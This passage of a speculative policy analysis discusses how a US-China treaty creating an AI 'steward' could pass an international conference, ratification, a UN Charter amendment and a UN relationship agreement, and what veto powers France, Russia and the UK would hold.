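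The two presidents could abandon their bargain with few legal consequences, even after the conference. But each country would already have told the other something about its most advanced systems, and neither could take that information back. They might therefore exchange general terms first and leave technical details until both countries had ratified.

At the conference, the two leading states would have only one vote each, but either could threaten to leave. The 54 states that could block the text would have to weigh that threat against the chance of a better draft. The conference would be most countries' last chance to change the terms by voting. Afterwards, each could only accept or reject the treaty for itself.

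France, Russia and the United Kingdom could not stop the treaty from taking effect. Each would have one vote at the conference and could then refuse to ratify, but the 60 ratifications needed could come from other countries. If they did not ratify, they would have no obligations to the steward. They could stop only the UN Charter amendment, and any one of them could do that alone.

The effect of that veto would depend on when the handover took place. If the steward were already governing the treaty's members, a French refusal to ratify the amendment would keep France and other outsiders free of the steward's orders and deny those orders priority over other treaties, but it would not remove the steward. The three countries also could not use the Security Council to order a shutdown, because the United States and China could each veto the resolution.

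If the charter instead postponed the handover until the amendment was in force, any one of the three could delay the scheme indefinitely. That would protect the rest of the world against a hasty handover by Washington and Beijing, but it would also let Russia keep the steward out of office over an unrelated dispute, such as sanctions.

Requiring a UN relationship agreement before the handover would be a compromise. The General Assembly would have to approve the agreement, so all UN members could vote while the decision was still reversible, and none would have a veto. In 1957 the International Atomic Energy Agency's agreement took effect only ten months after governments authorised talks, and most of that work overlapped with ratification of the agency's statute. An agreement for a steward would be more contentious. The leading states would also have to accept the requirement when they made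 their original bargain.

The United States and China would probably want France, Russia and the United Kingdom to accept the arrangement before the handover, even though the treaty could take effect without them. All three have nuclear weapons, and a government that could not legally block a steward might still threaten its data centres.
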